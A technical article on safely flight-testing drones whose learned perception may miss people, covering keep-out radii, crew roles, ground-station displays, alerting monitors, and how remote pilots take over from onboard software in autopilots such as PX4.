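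The drone flew two kinds of path. In fly-bys, which imitated a search, it passed about 50 feet to one side of the participants in a roughly straight line, at heights of 50 to 200 feet. In orbits, which imitated the inspection of a known scene, it circled them at the same heights and at horizontal distances of 50 to 300 feet. The team set up no-fly zones around participants, buildings, trees and power lines, and the drone returned to its launch point automatically if it lost its link for more than five seconds.

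The flights over the dummy let the crew rehearse the paths and procedures before anyone stood beneath the camera, but they provided little evidence of the aircraft's reliability. Sixteen flights of average length total just over four hours. By the same reasoning as for the detector, four hours without a failure is still compatible with an average of one failure every hour and a half. Confidence that the drone would stay in the air had to come from its record elsewhere.

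### What the keep-out radii cover

The no-fly zone around each participant grew with the drone's height, and Slagel and colleagues list its radius for five heights. Without air resistance, a drone whose motors stop at height h falls for a time t = √(2h/g) and keeps its horizontal speed on the way down. A zone of radius r is therefore large enough for the drone to land before reaching the participant at speeds up to r/t.

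| Height | Keep-out radius | Time to fall | Highest speed covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ft (61.0 m) | 40 ft (12.2 m) | 3.5 s | 3.5 m/s |
| 150 ft (45.7 m) | 35 ft (10.7 m) | 3.1 s | 3.5 m/s |
| 100 ft (30.5 m) | 20 ft (6.1 m) | 2.5 s | 2.4 m/s |
| 50 ft (15.2 m) | 10 ft (3.0 m) | 1.8 s | 1.7 m/s |
| 25 ft (7.6 m) | 10 ft (3.0 m) | 1.2 s | 2.4 m/s |

These are low speeds for a drone. At a height of 50 feet, the radius is only large enough for a drone flying at a brisk walking pace. At 200 feet, a drone flying towards a participant at 5 m/s would travel 17.6 metres during its fall, which is beyond the 12.2-metre radius. The one-to-one rule that EASA uses for the ground risk buffer would require 200 feet at that height, five times NASA's radius. EASA's rule protects uninvolved people, whereas NASA's participants had a part in the test, but this difference does not affect how far a falling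 drone travels.

The direction of flight protected the participants better than the radii did. On a fly-by, a drone that loses power comes down further along its track, still about 50 feet to the side of the person. On an orbit, it leaves the circle along a tangent. If it loses power at 5 m/s and a height of 200 feet on the smallest orbit, 50 feet from the participant, it lands about 76 feet away from them. This protection disappears whenever the drone heads towards someone, which can happen as it turns onto its path or flies straight back to the launch point after losing its link, so the team has to check those legs as well.

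At an altitude of 200 feet, the planned fly-by also left little room for error. The track ran about 50 feet from the participants and the no-fly zone reached 40 feet, leaving a gap of about 10 feet (3 metres). EASA's default allowance for ordinary position errors is 7 metres, so a drone following its route correctly could still have entered the zone. At an altitude of 50 feet, the gap was 12 metres, which is more than the allowance.

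With the detector out of the loop, the participants' safety depended mainly on the aircraft continuing to work and the crew keeping it on its path. NASA had chosen the Skydio partly for its flight control system and its automatic return. The drone's small size would have limited any injury if both had failed.

In the project's second set of flights, at Kennedy Space Center in February 2025, a helicopter carrying cameras flew directly over a staged scene at about 50 metres and then circled it twice at a distance of 75 metres. Eleven people took part, and in some scenes they lay on the ground as casualties. A keep-out radius cannot protect people directly beneath the aircraft, so their safety during that pass depended, even more than in the first set of flights, on the helicopter and whoever was flying it.

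### Recording commands before obeying them

In an earlier series of flights on the same range, NASA engineers kept people away and gradually gave control of the aircraft to new software. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues) describes an eight-motor drone with research computers that monitored hazards and selected a response. The selected response was to hover if the drone came within 50 feet of a building, to fly to an assigned landing point if it lost its radio link to the pilot, and to land immediately if its battery was nearly empty or its satellite navigation was poor.

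On the first 61 flights, between August 2021 and July 2022, the research computers had no connection to the autopilot. They recorded the commands they would have sent, and the engineers checked these after each flight. On the next 54 flights, which ended in October 2023, the autopilot executed the commands. The pilot could cut the connection at any time with a relay on a dedicated radio channel.

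The range had no buildings or crowds, so the engineers added virtual ones to the software's map. A waypoint route led the drone past them in a planned order. When the drone stopped or began to land in response to a hazard, the pilot typically opened the relay, flew the drone past it, and closed the relay for the next leg.

On one flight, the pilot flew for about half a minute with the relay open, and the drone moved over a dense virtual crowd. The software was sending a command to land immediately once a second, so the drone began to descend as soon as the pilot closed the relay. The engineers had designed it to do that, but a pilot who reconnects experimental software without checking its pending commands could get an unexpected landing. On another flight, a real drop in signal strength interrupted the staged hazards. The autopilot began its own return, and the pilot stopped it and hovered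 for about a minute until the signal recovered.

The recorded flights were a good guide to the Langley software's later flights, whereas Lee's network performed well on recorded flights but then failed every simulated mission. One likely reason for the difference is that the Langley software chose from a few prepared actions instead of steering continuously. The pilot usually took over soon after each action, so small errors had no time to build up. The software's main inputs also did not depend on what a camera saw.

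The use of virtual obstacles limits what the flights can show about perception. The software compared the drone's position with a stored map of buildings, so it never had to detect one. Ancel and colleagues conclude that the virtual obstacles gave good verification, meaning evidence that the software did what its designers intended, but not full validation, which would show that it works in the real environment. After 115 flights, NASA knew that the drone would stop for a building on its map, but the flights had not tested whether a learned detector could put a real building or crowd on that map.

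### Safety pilots on board

In an older series of tests, software chose real landing sites, sometimes with people nearby, and a pilot stayed on board to correct it. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, analyses 21 flights of a modified UH-1 military helicopter between December 2017 and May 2018. The software searched for landing sites with lidar and applied fixed rules about size, slope and obstacles. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed the flights only with a qualified helicopter commander on board as safety pilot.

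The first six flights, at a Marine Corps base in Virginia, were scripted. The team placed equipment cases on the ground as obstacles and drove a golf cart into the landing area during an approach to check that the helicopter would break off. The helicopter landed by itself 33 times without breaking any of the rules. Costello and colleagues had set the pass mark at 25 landings without the pilot having to abort an approach because of a violation. By the 3/n estimate, 33 landings without a violation are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9 per cent.

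That record leaves out the takeovers that matter most for people on the ground. On the first scripted flight, the software picked one landing spot too close to a road and another too close to ground personnel. The pilot disengaged it and chose better ones. The rejected spots met every written requirement, so the results for that day show no aborted approaches. A team that counts only rule violations can pass a system that repeatedly selects landing spots near people, so it should record every takeover and the pilot's reason for it.

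The next 15 flights took place at Twentynine Palms, a Marine Corps base in the Californian desert, where Marines chose the landing areas to suit their exercise. The helicopter made 46 more landings by itself, one of them in a dust cloud that hid the ground. But the software treated any object 11 inches high as a hazard, so it rejected areas with small shrubs where the pilot could land safely. On one flight, Marines marked a landing spot with sandbags, and the software treated the sandbags as obstacles and avoided them. The pilot took over and landed where the Marines wanted.

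Costello and colleagues concluded that none of the software's decisions would have been unsafe, but they judged the system unsuitable for the mission. Senior naval officers who certify pilots were unanimous that it could not yet make decisions reserved for a qualified pilot. The scripted flights had not revealed the problem because the test team had chosen the obstacles with the requirements in mind. Before a system moves to the next stage, people outside the development team should choose some of the sites and objects used to test it.

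An onboard pilot is most useful when the takeover is simple and fast. In a talk published by Flight Test Safety, a forum for test crews, engineers from the light-aircraft maker Pipistrel and its flight-control partner describe testing the controls of an uncrewed aircraft in a two-seat version. Clutches connected the experimental actuators to the ordinary mechanical controls. A button released the clutches in 50 to 100 milliseconds, leaving the pilot with a conventional aeroplane. If the button failed, the crew could cut the power, overpower the actuators or, as a last resort, fire a parachute for the whole aircraft.

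The engineers also divided the most dangerous manoeuvre, automatic landing, into smaller steps. The aircraft first flew the landing sequence at a safe height, with no runway beneath it. It then flew real approaches, which the crew broke off at lower and lower heights, before touching down. The crew flew these tests in light winds, using the longest runway in Slovenia. By the time of the talk, the aircraft had made 65 automatic landings, and the normal disconnection had worked every time. A team testing perception could approach a dummy in the same way, lowering its minimum height only after each set of successful approaches.

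The engineers acknowledged the obvious drawback of putting a crew on board an aircraft with unproven controls. They also decided that a test pilot alone could not watch everything, so they added a system expert. Small drones can carry neither, so the results apply to them only in part. The 50 to 100 milliseconds cover only the release of the clutches, not the time the pilot needs to notice a problem. A pilot on board can also see the ground through the window and disconnect without a radio link, whereas a remote pilot may have only the drone's video and has to send every command over the link.

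### When the staged hazard wins

A staged test also needs a plan in case the aircraft fails it. In Amazon's test at Pendleton on 21 February 2025, which simulated the climb after a delivery, the drone overhead triggered a descent as intended, but the MK30 came down on the cart. The NTSB recorded clear skies, ten miles of visibility and a 6-knot wind, and Amazon reported no mechanical fault before the accident. The remote pilot had 215 hours on the model. The agency listed the pilot's control of the aircraft and the effect of ground equipment in its findings, but did not explain what the pilot could have done differently.

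The part of the accident that matters most for crew safety came after the landing, when the MK30, at rest beside the cart, climbed again without a command. Anyone who had walked over to inspect it or move the cart would have been next to the propellers as they started. A test crew should therefore stay back until the pilot has confirmed that the motors cannot restart.

The test also combined two hazards, so that avoiding the drone above brought the MK30 down towards the cart. Such combinations can occur in service and are worth testing, but in a gradual programme testers try each hazard alone first and use something soft in place of the cart.

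MK30s have since hit other obstacles in the same phase of flight. On 20 November 2026, one dropped off a parcel in a back garden near Detroit and hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away. It crashed onto a neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines, according to Gil (2026) in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*. Other MK30s had struck an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025 and an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026.

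Amazon told Gil that such incidents are extremely rare, and says that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. A hazard that occurs once in 10,000 flights has less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a test series as long as the UH-1's 79 landings. At 6,000 flights a day over the homes of people who never agreed to take part in a test, it would occur roughly every other day.

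## What the crew can see and notice from the ground station

A pilot on board can feel turbulence and smell smoke, but a remote pilot has only the ground station's displays and, if the aircraft is close enough, a direct view of it. In *The unseen hand*, Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher at San Jose State University and NASA, told Marchbank that a remote pilot may have no idea that the aircraft is flying through hail. The pilot may also be unaware that the perception system has failed to detect a person.

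### The displays

A typical ground station shows the aircraft's position, planned route and geofence on a map. Next to the map, it lists the aircraft's height, speed, battery charge, link strength and flight mode. The mode indicates what the autopilot is doing, such as following the waypoint route or returning to the launch point.

*Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS* (Ljungren, 2023) describes a station built for one person to supervise up to six security drones flying out of sight. The safety consultancy Anzen Unmanned wrote the report for the FAA. Each drone has its own column on the screens, showing from top to bottom the weather, nearby aircraft, camera video, control buttons, and a small map with a message log. A yellow caution signals a possible problem. A red warning calls for immediate action, so it comes with a sound and a flashing border around that drone's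 column.

Almost all of this information is about the aircraft. When a drone descends towards the person on the lawn whom its detector missed, the crew can see the danger only in the video, and only if the person is visible there.

Even the information about the aircraft is easy to miss. Ljungren reports that operators sometimes did not notice that a drone had switched to return mode, or failed to restart a mission when the drone was waiting for a command. The weather panel filled a quarter of each drone's display but left out cloud height and visibility, both of which affected the flights.

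Combining separate views also takes effort. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of displays for drone fleets, notes that operators have to mentally rotate one view to match another. For example, when a drone faces south, east is on the left of its video but on the right of a map with north at the top.

Displays can also freeze. Marchbank recounts the August 2021 crash of a Global Hawk, a large US military drone, whose ground workstation locked up 14 hours into the flight. Cutting the link would have let the drone descend as programmed, but the pilot did not cut it, so the aircraft arrived too high, missed the runway and hit the ground. A frozen perception computer is harder to notice, because the video shows no boxes whether the detector has stopped or has found nobody. Showing the age of the latest result, such as "0.1 seconds", lets the crew tell the difference.

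### Showing the perception output

The usual way to show a detector's output is to draw a box around each detection on the live video, with a label and a confidence score. This makes false detections easy to spot, such as a box labelled "bench" around a barn roof. A missed person is harder to spot because the crew has to find the person in the video and then notice that there is no box. It may help to shade in green the ground that the system treats as clear and mark the landing spot it has chosen, since a person standing in a green area is easier to notice than a missing box.

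Most detectors discard results below a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the detector gives a person on the lawn a score of 0.4, neither the planner nor the display receives that detection. Drawing these weaker detections as faint boxes lets a test engineer see people the detector is barely detecting, but it also clutters the picture.

The display should also show the next manoeuvre before it begins, so that the crew has time to object. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* reports a simulator study in which people's main complaint about an automated pilot was its lack of transparency. The screen drew a straight line to the next point, but the aircraft had to fly a wide curve to reach it, so it seemed slow to obey. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, who ran the study, suggest drawing the curve. This matters for safety because a pilot who doesn't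 know what a correct manoeuvre looks like will be slow to notice a mistake.

The crew sees the video late because encoding, sending and decoding it take time. If the delay is half a second, a drone descending at 2 m/s is already a metre lower than the picture shows. Detection boxes can also arrive later than the frames they belong to. If they lag by 0.3 seconds while the drone turns at 30 degrees per second, each box is off by 9 degrees. With a forward camera that covers 70 degrees, that is about an eighth of the picture's width, so a correct detection looks like an error. The software can prevent this by holding each frame until its boxes arrive, but that delays the video further.

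At a height of 30 metres, a downward-facing camera with a 70-degree field of view covers a strip 42 metres wide. In an image 4,000 pixels wide, a person half a metre wide at the shoulders spans about 48 pixels. If the link to the ground station carries video only 1,280 pixels wide, the same person spans about 15, and compression can blur a green jacket into the grass. The onboard detector may be working from the sharper original, so it can detect people the crew cannot see. The crew can therefore use live video to catch some of the detector's errors, but not to confirm that the ground is empty.

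### Who watches what

No one on a test crew can watch the screens, the aircraft and the ground at the same time. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Role | Watches | Is best placed to notice | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot | Map, flight mode, battery and link | A departure from the route or an unexpected mode | Command a hold, return or landing |
| Safety pilot | The aircraft, with a controller in hand | An unexpected movement | Take control |
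| Visual observer | The ground and sky around the aircraft | Someone walking in, or another aircraft | Call a stop |
| Test engineer | Perception output and computer status | A false detection or an output that has stopped updating | Call a stop |

Small teams often combine these roles. In the flights that Ljungren describes, the safety pilots at each site also served as visual observers. Having one person serve as both remote pilot and safety pilot is riskier in a closed-loop test, because that person has to keep looking back and forth between the screen and the aircraft.

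Even when all four roles are filled, the whole crew can overlook a missed detection. The observer sees a person on the lawn but can't see the detector's output, and the engineer sees only the output, where that person is missing. The crew can catch the miss with a spoken check before each descent. The observer reports everyone near the landing spot, the engineer confirms that each of them appears in the output, and the pilot allows the descent only if the two reports match.

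Anyone on the crew should be able to call a stop. US rules give the remote pilot in command final authority over the flight, but the pilot can agree beforehand to stop first and discuss the reason later. The crew needs to agree on what "stop" means at each stage. Hovering may be right at 30 metres, but a drone 2 metres above someone's head should climb or move away.

A stop call also has to reach the pilot. Communication was the problem Ljungren's crews raised most often. They talked over an internet call, and the safety pilots at the sites muted their microphones when not speaking to keep out background noise. Ljungren recommends this arrangement for one operator with several sites, but a safety pilot then has to unmute before shouting "stop". In a test with one aircraft near people, the observer's microphone should stay open.

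Ljungren's crews banned conversation unrelated to the flight, but messages about the flight could also distract them. Safety pilots at an airport reported aircraft movements that turned out not to matter, and the extra radio traffic took up the operator's attention. When handing over control, one person said "your controls" and the other replied "my controls" to avoid confusion over who was flying.

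### How well people monitor automation

Hobbs told Marchbank that people are not good at monitoring automation when little is happening, and that a sudden emergency can startle them. Ljungren's results support the first point. Supervisors and safety pilots both reported boredom. Observers saw the supervisors grow complacent and react more slowly to unusual events, but did not see the safety pilots' reactions slow.

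To test what happens when automation takes over more of the work, Agbeyibor and colleagues put 28 non-pilots in a simulated aircraft cabin and asked them to identify ships along a coast while an automated pilot flew. Entering the danger zone around an armed ship damaged the aircraft. In the simpler mode, the automated pilot followed waypoints and the participants had to redirect it around the danger zones. In the more advanced mode, it avoided the zones by itself.

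The advanced mode reduced damage when there were many ships, but made no difference to the results when there were few. Participants also seemed to know less about what was going on in the advanced mode, where 44.4 per cent passed a question about the scene, compared with 70.3 per cent in the simpler mode. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants answered only one question in each condition and the questions differed. In the simpler mode they had to say how many red ships had appeared, and in the advanced mode which quarter of the area had the fewest ships.

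The study's stronger evidence comes from failures of the safety software. With many ships moving at once, the software sometimes could not find a path that avoided every zone. It gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on into danger. If participants did not notice and steer away, the aircraft took damage. Eye trackers showed that people looked at the control station just as much in the advanced mode as in the simpler one, so looking away was probably not the problem. A test team should therefore not assume that a pilot who is watching the screen will catch an error.

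Participants who experienced a failure said they trusted the automated pilot less afterwards. Agbeyibor and colleagues consider this a useful correction, because trust should match a system's reliability. A crew testing near people should not have to learn how reliable the system is from a failure in flight. Before the test, engineers can show the pilots recordings of the detector's worst misses, preferably over similar ground and in similar light, so that a run of good approaches does not persuade them that the detector always works.

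Shorter sessions can help too. Ljungren recommends a break of at least 15 minutes every two hours, based on FAA guidance for air traffic controllers. Bad weather compressed the project's schedule, and one series of flights ran for four hours.

### One person, several aircraft

Several recent studies of monitoring are about how many drones one person can supervise. In Ljungren's flight tests in June 2023, two operators took turns supervising up to six drones, some real and some simulated, over 87 flights. The crew rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar factors. The median score was 23 out of 100, compared with 56 for robot operation in an earlier review of many studies.

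That comparison is only partly reassuring because the median includes the supervisors and safety pilots, some of whom were bored, and a low score can mean that someone has stopped paying close attention. The highest score, 87, came when warnings about nearby aircraft overlapped at three sites. With two warnings already in progress, the operator took 24.7 seconds to respond to the third, compared with the 9 seconds assumed in the team's model. The drones still kept a safe distance from the other aircraft.

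Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, asked six professional pilots from the delivery company Wing to supervise simulated drones in two one-hour sessions, with about 30 drones in the first and about 76 in the second. Estimates based on heart rate, eye movements and other measurements never showed overload, and the pilots answered more than 92 per cent of questions about the situation correctly.

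Most of the errors involved a weather change near the end of each session. The weather report on the screen changed to conditions in which the pilots were supposed to pause operations, but no alert drew attention to it. In the first session, four of the six pilots had not paused about two minutes later, and three still had not after more than five minutes. The pilots gave eight wrong answers to 108 questions in that session, and seven of those were among the 12 answers that depended on noticing the weather. Most of the other questions were easier, because nothing was about to change and "no" was correct. The pilots did better in the second session, which Adams and colleagues attribute to learning.

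A simulator study with six pilots is not enough to debunk the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse, although Adams and colleagues conclude that their results do. NASA slides by Sadler and Brandt cite earlier work in which controlling several drones raised workload considerably and reduced awareness. Both findings can hold if the number of drones matters less than how much work each one creates. Wing's drones flew their deliveries without help, and the pilots mainly had to decide whether to pause departures. According to the trade news site DroneLife, research from a 2025 meeting of a working group on multi-aircraft operations also found that communication demands affected workload more than the number of drones did.

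A drone with unproven perception takes a lot of work to monitor, because someone has to compare the perception system's output with the real scene throughout each approach. The results from Wing therefore do not justify giving a test pilot a second aircraft to watch.

Even one drone can be harder to monitor than a vehicle on the ground. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched a simulated car or drone while up to three others closed in on it. They reported lower awareness and higher workload with the drone, where hazards could also come from above and below. A vest that vibrated to show the hazards' locations raised their reported awareness without adding to their reported workload, even with the screens off. Participants rated themselves, so the results may reflect their confidence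 more than their knowledge.

A vest like this could help a safety pilot who must keep watching the aircraft. However, the simulator had the true position of every hazard. If a real vest took its information from the detector under test, it would not vibrate for the person on the lawn, and the pilot might take the lack of vibration to mean that the ground was clear.

### Alerts from written rules

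With an alert, the crew do not have to notice a change themselves, but engineers first have to define what should trigger the alert. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes runtime monitors for aircraft made by Volocopter, a German developer of electric air taxis and cargo drones. Engineers wrote the monitors' rules in RTLola, a formal language in which every statement has one exact meaning, and software translated the rules into a working monitor.

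A rule in RTLola has three parts. Input streams carry sensor readings, such as height. Output streams calculate values from those readings, such as the average height over the last minute. Triggers send the operator a message when a condition is met, such as an average height above 300.

One of the project's monitors calculated the distance to each side of the geofence and estimated the time until the aircraft would cross it. The time estimate is more useful to a pilot than distance alone. A drone flying at 12 m/s, 60 metres from the boundary, will reach it in five seconds if it is heading straight towards it, but is in no immediate danger of crossing if it is flying parallel to it. Another monitor used rotor speeds and other readings to identify the phase of flight, such as take-off or landing, and checked that the readings always matched a phase.

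The team tried the rules first on recorded flights, then in simulation, and finally on test flights of the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry 200 kilograms. The rules stayed the same, and only the software that fed data into the monitor changed. In the test flights, the monitor sent its reports to the remote pilot's ground station, and the pilot decided how to respond. A team testing learned perception can use the same sequence to check how often an alert would have sounded on past flights before a crew relies on it.

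These monitors check the state of the aircraft and its equipment. They could warn that the drone is about to leave the test area, but not that its detector has missed a person, because none of their inputs contain the true positions of people. Detecting a missed person requires independent evidence about the scene, such as a second sensor.

### Alerts with a chosen miss rate

Some dangers are hard to define with a rule. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) used simulated flights to train a system that warns test pilots when to abort a manoeuvre. The user sets the largest acceptable miss rate, the share of dangerous flights in which the warning does not come in time.

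In an example from Feldman and colleagues, a pilot moves the rudder sharply one way and then the other in an aircraft whose exact handling is unknown. The flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half the acceleration of gravity. They simulated the manoeuvre with randomly varied handling until they had 50 unsafe flights, and took the data from 0.25 seconds before each one crossed the limit. During a new flight, the software predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead and measures the distance from that prediction to the nearest unsafe example and to the nearest safe one. The difference between the two distances gives a score, and a low score indicates danger.

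The 50 unsafe examples also set the threshold for the alert. With N examples and a chosen miss rate ε, the software sorts their scores from lowest to highest and places the threshold at number k:

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

For a miss rate of 10 per cent, k is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46. The threshold is then the 46th score, so the alert would have caught 46 of the 50 known cases. If a new unsafe flight is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, the chance of missing it is at most 10 per cent.

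The formula also limits how low a miss rate can be guaranteed with a small set of examples. For a miss rate of 1 per cent, k is 51, but there are only 50 scores, so the alert would have to sound constantly. The lowest rate that 50 examples can support is 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. A miss rate of one in a thousand would require 999 unsafe examples. A simulator can produce that many rudder manoeuvres, but 999 realistic cases of a detector missing a person are much harder to collect.

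Feldman and colleagues built the monitor ten times from different sets of flights and tested it on 500 simulated flights. Its miss rate stayed within the chosen limit. A simpler alert based only on the predicted sideways acceleration also performed well, and the full method did not produce fewer false alarms. The full method is meant for dangers that nobody can reduce to a single number.

The guarantee holds only if the real aircraft behaves like one of the simulated ones. No pilot has tried the warning, which comes 0.25 seconds ahead. That is a quarter of the reaction time that EASA assumes by default, so a person would probably respond too late. Predicting further ahead would give the pilot more time, but the predictions would be less certain and there would be more false alarms.

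### Missed alarms and false alarms

Making an alert more sensitive reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. When danger is rare, even a good alert system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 approaches are dangerous, and an alert sounds on 95 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the safe ones. It would sound on 9 or 10 dangerous approaches and about 50 safe ones, so only about one alert in six would be real. If a less sensitive setting sounds on 80 per cent of dangerous approaches and 1 per cent of safe ones, nearly half the alerts are real, but the crew gets no warning on two of the ten dangerous approaches.

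False and irrelevant alerts can make a crew slower to respond to real ones. At Ljungren's station, alarms sounded during routine checks before and after flights while the operator was supervising other drones in the air. The operator could not silence warnings about nearby aircraft, and Ljungren found that the constant noise desensitised operators to real alerts. The team then required that operators be able to mute an alert they had acknowledged, while any new alert would still sound. Warnings would also take priority over cautions.

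Splitting alerts into cautions and warnings can help the crew respond faster. Ljungren describes an operator who handled a warning faster than the model predicted, and attributes this to an earlier caution that had prepared the operator. In a landing test, a flickering detection could trigger a caution, and a person entering the landing area could trigger a warning.

Engineers can also reduce false alarms by averaging readings over time, but this delays real alerts. In the RTLola example with a one-minute average, a drone climbing from the ground at a steady 5 m/s would be at 450 metres when its average height passed 300 metres. For a drone descending towards a person, averaging over even a few seconds may delay the alert too long.

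A test team can accept more false alarms than a delivery company, because the team only has to repeat the approach after each one. The crew should break off the approach on every warning, even after five false ones, because the pilot may not have time to work out whether the sixth is real. If warnings become so frequent that the team can hardly complete an approach, it should go back to open-loop flights and find the cause before making the alert less sensitive.

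## How a remote pilot takes over and how long it takes

After an alert or a shouted "stop", someone has to take over, either by steering the aircraft directly or by commanding a prepared action. Some methods take much longer than others, and a badly prepared takeover can itself cause a crash.

### From one button to full manual control

The table orders the forms of takeover by how much they require of the pilot. Its descriptions of hold, return and land follow *Flight Modes (Multicopter)*, part of the documentation for PX4, a common open-source autopilot.

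| Form | What the aircraft does | What the pilot needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stops and hovers where it is | That it can safely stay there |
| Return | Climbs to a safe height, flies to the launch point or another prepared place, and lands | That the climb and the way back are clear |
| Land | Descends immediately | That nobody is underneath |
| Switch to another autopilot mode | Depends on the mode | What the new mode does and where the control sticks are |
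| Steer by hand | Follows the sticks | Which way the aircraft is facing and where it should go |

A hold command is usually the best first response to a perception error, because it stops the approach and gives the crew time to think. A land command is often the worst. If the drone is descending towards a person its detector missed, a land command will keep it descending.

Steering by hand can get the drone out of situations where no prepared action is safe, such as hovering under a tree just above someone's head. It also takes the most skill. Left and right are reversed when the drone faces the pilot, and from a distance the pilot may not be able to tell which way a small multirotor is facing.

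### How the pilot displaces the onboard computer

In PX4, the flight mode determines whose commands the autopilot follows. During a closed-loop test, the computer running the perception and planning software typically steers the aircraft through "offboard" mode. According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, the computer must signal at least twice a second that it is still working. If the signal stops, PX4 leaves offboard mode after a set delay and lands or takes another preset action.

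The signal does not show that the commands make sense, so a planner that steers towards a person but sends ten commands a second easily passes the check. Some onboard computers use ROS 2, a common set of robotics software, and send the signal separately from the movement commands. If the planner freezes while the program that sends the signal keeps running, the autopilot could keep following the last command, such as a descent at 2 m/s.

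By default, moving the sticks on the pilot's handheld controller has no effect in offboard mode, and the pilot can use the controller only to change modes. Developers can turn on a stick override, which switches the drone to Position mode when the pilot moves a stick far enough. In Position mode, the sticks steer the drone, and it brakes and holds its position when the pilot releases them.

PX4's *Offboard Control* recommends the stick override as the best way to take control. It also describes an alternative, a switch that turns offboard mode on and off. When the pilot turns offboard mode off, the drone enters whichever mode a second switch selects, and a startled pilot may not remember which one that is.

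Teams can easily overlook the override setting. In the forum thread *How to use QGround Controller or RC controller to emergency control*, a user could not use the controller's switch to take a drone out of offboard mode while a script was running. One reply explained that the override does not cover offboard mode by default. A crew that has practised the override only on waypoint missions may therefore find that moving the sticks has no effect in its first closed-loop test.

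The sticks can also stop working as an override after the autopilot detects a fault. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains that after most faults the drone first hovers for a set time so that the user can intervene before it returns or lands. During this hover, the pilot can take over by switching modes but not by moving the sticks, so crews need to practise both methods.

After a takeover, the onboard computer should not be able to take control back. PX4 accepts requests for offboard mode by software message as well as from the pilot's controller, so the test software could request the mode again unless the developers prevent this. NASA prevented it in its flights at Langley with a relay that, when open, blocked all commands to the autopilot.

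### When the position data are bad

Hold, return and Position mode all rely on the drone's estimate of its position. If PX4 detects that this estimate is unusable while the pilot is flying in Position mode, it switches to Altitude mode, or to Stabilized mode if it has no usable height estimate either. In both modes the drone levels out when the pilot releases the sticks, but it does not brake. If a pilot takes over at 10 m/s and lets go, the drone carries on and then drifts with the wind, which at 5 m/s can move it 25 metres in five seconds.

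If the drone is flying automatically when it loses its position, PX4 tries to return, then to land, and finally to descend with no control over where it comes down. The pilot should check the display after any takeover, because the drone may not be in the mode the pilot selected.

PX4 rejects a position estimate when the sensor data stop or the calculated error grows too large. A wrong estimate that passes both checks is more dangerous than one PX4 rejects. If the estimate drifts north at 2 m/s while the drone hovers, the autopilot flies south at 2 m/s to correct the apparent drift, and a hold command will not stop it.

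In *Stick mixing while in Guided Mode*, two users of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, disagree about which mode a pilot should use to take over an indoor drone. One recommends altitude hold because it is much safer if the position estimate is wrong. The user who asked replies that the drone might then drift, which could be more dangerous. Outdoors with good satellite reception, Position mode is the better first choice. If the drone keeps moving after it should have stopped, the pilot can switch to Altitude mode and steer.

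On 11 December 2025, a fixed-wing drone on a test flight over Salisbury Plain in England left its geofenced area because the navigation module under test was faulty. According to *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), a report by the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, the crew tried but failed to restore accurate navigation. They ended the flight after confirming that the drone was not over a populated area. The AAIB reports that the operator has since added a fallback to other navigation sources and a clear alert for the remote pilot.

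### Sticks in the wrong place

During automatic flight, the throttle stick often has no effect, so a pilot can leave it in any position without noticing. When the pilot takes over, the drone starts responding to that position. In Position mode, a centred stick keeps the drone at its current height. In a more manual mode, the stick sets the thrust, so a stick left near the bottom can make the drone fall.

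On 27 June 2023, a Malloy T150, a large eight-motor drone, breached its geofence near Lincoln during a training flight in manual mode, and the autopilot switched to an automated mode. The AAIB's *Malloy Aeronautics T150* (2024) explains that the pilot responded by reducing the throttle and switching back to manual. The throttle was then too low, the pilot could not regain control, and the crash destroyed the drone. The report adds that the pilot had 150 hours of experience but only two on this model. The operator no longer uses the manual mode.

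The opposite mistake contributed to an incident during one of Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues' own test flights, described in *HIFuzz* (2023). A corner of the planned route overlapped the geofence, and the pilot had not set any action for a breach. The drone left its route and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. A replay showed that the pilot had left the throttle above neutral. The pilot also lost track of where the drone was going and did not act in time.

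Chambers and colleagues consider blaming the operator for such accidents short-sighted, because people will always make mistakes. They use a method called HIFuzz to look for mistakes that the system handles badly. Software first simulates many combinations of pilot actions, such as full throttle during take-off followed by a change of mode. People then repeat selected combinations in a simulator and test a few of them in real flights. A test team could use the same approach to find which stick positions make a takeover dangerous and add them to its checklist.

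### NASA's rule: the safety pilot stays in command

A remote pilot should be able to take over without waiting for anyone's permission. Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues describe the rule for small drones at NASA's Langley Research Center in *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program*. The safety pilot is the pilot in command and may temporarily let software, a ground station operator or another pilot fly the aircraft, but remains responsible throughout and can override any of them and take control at any moment.

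The rule gives the safety pilot the authority to intervene, which settles in advance what happens when the pilot wants to stop and an engineer wants a few more seconds of data. It also applies when a visiting test pilot is more senior or more experienced. The team still has to provide a control that works in every mode.

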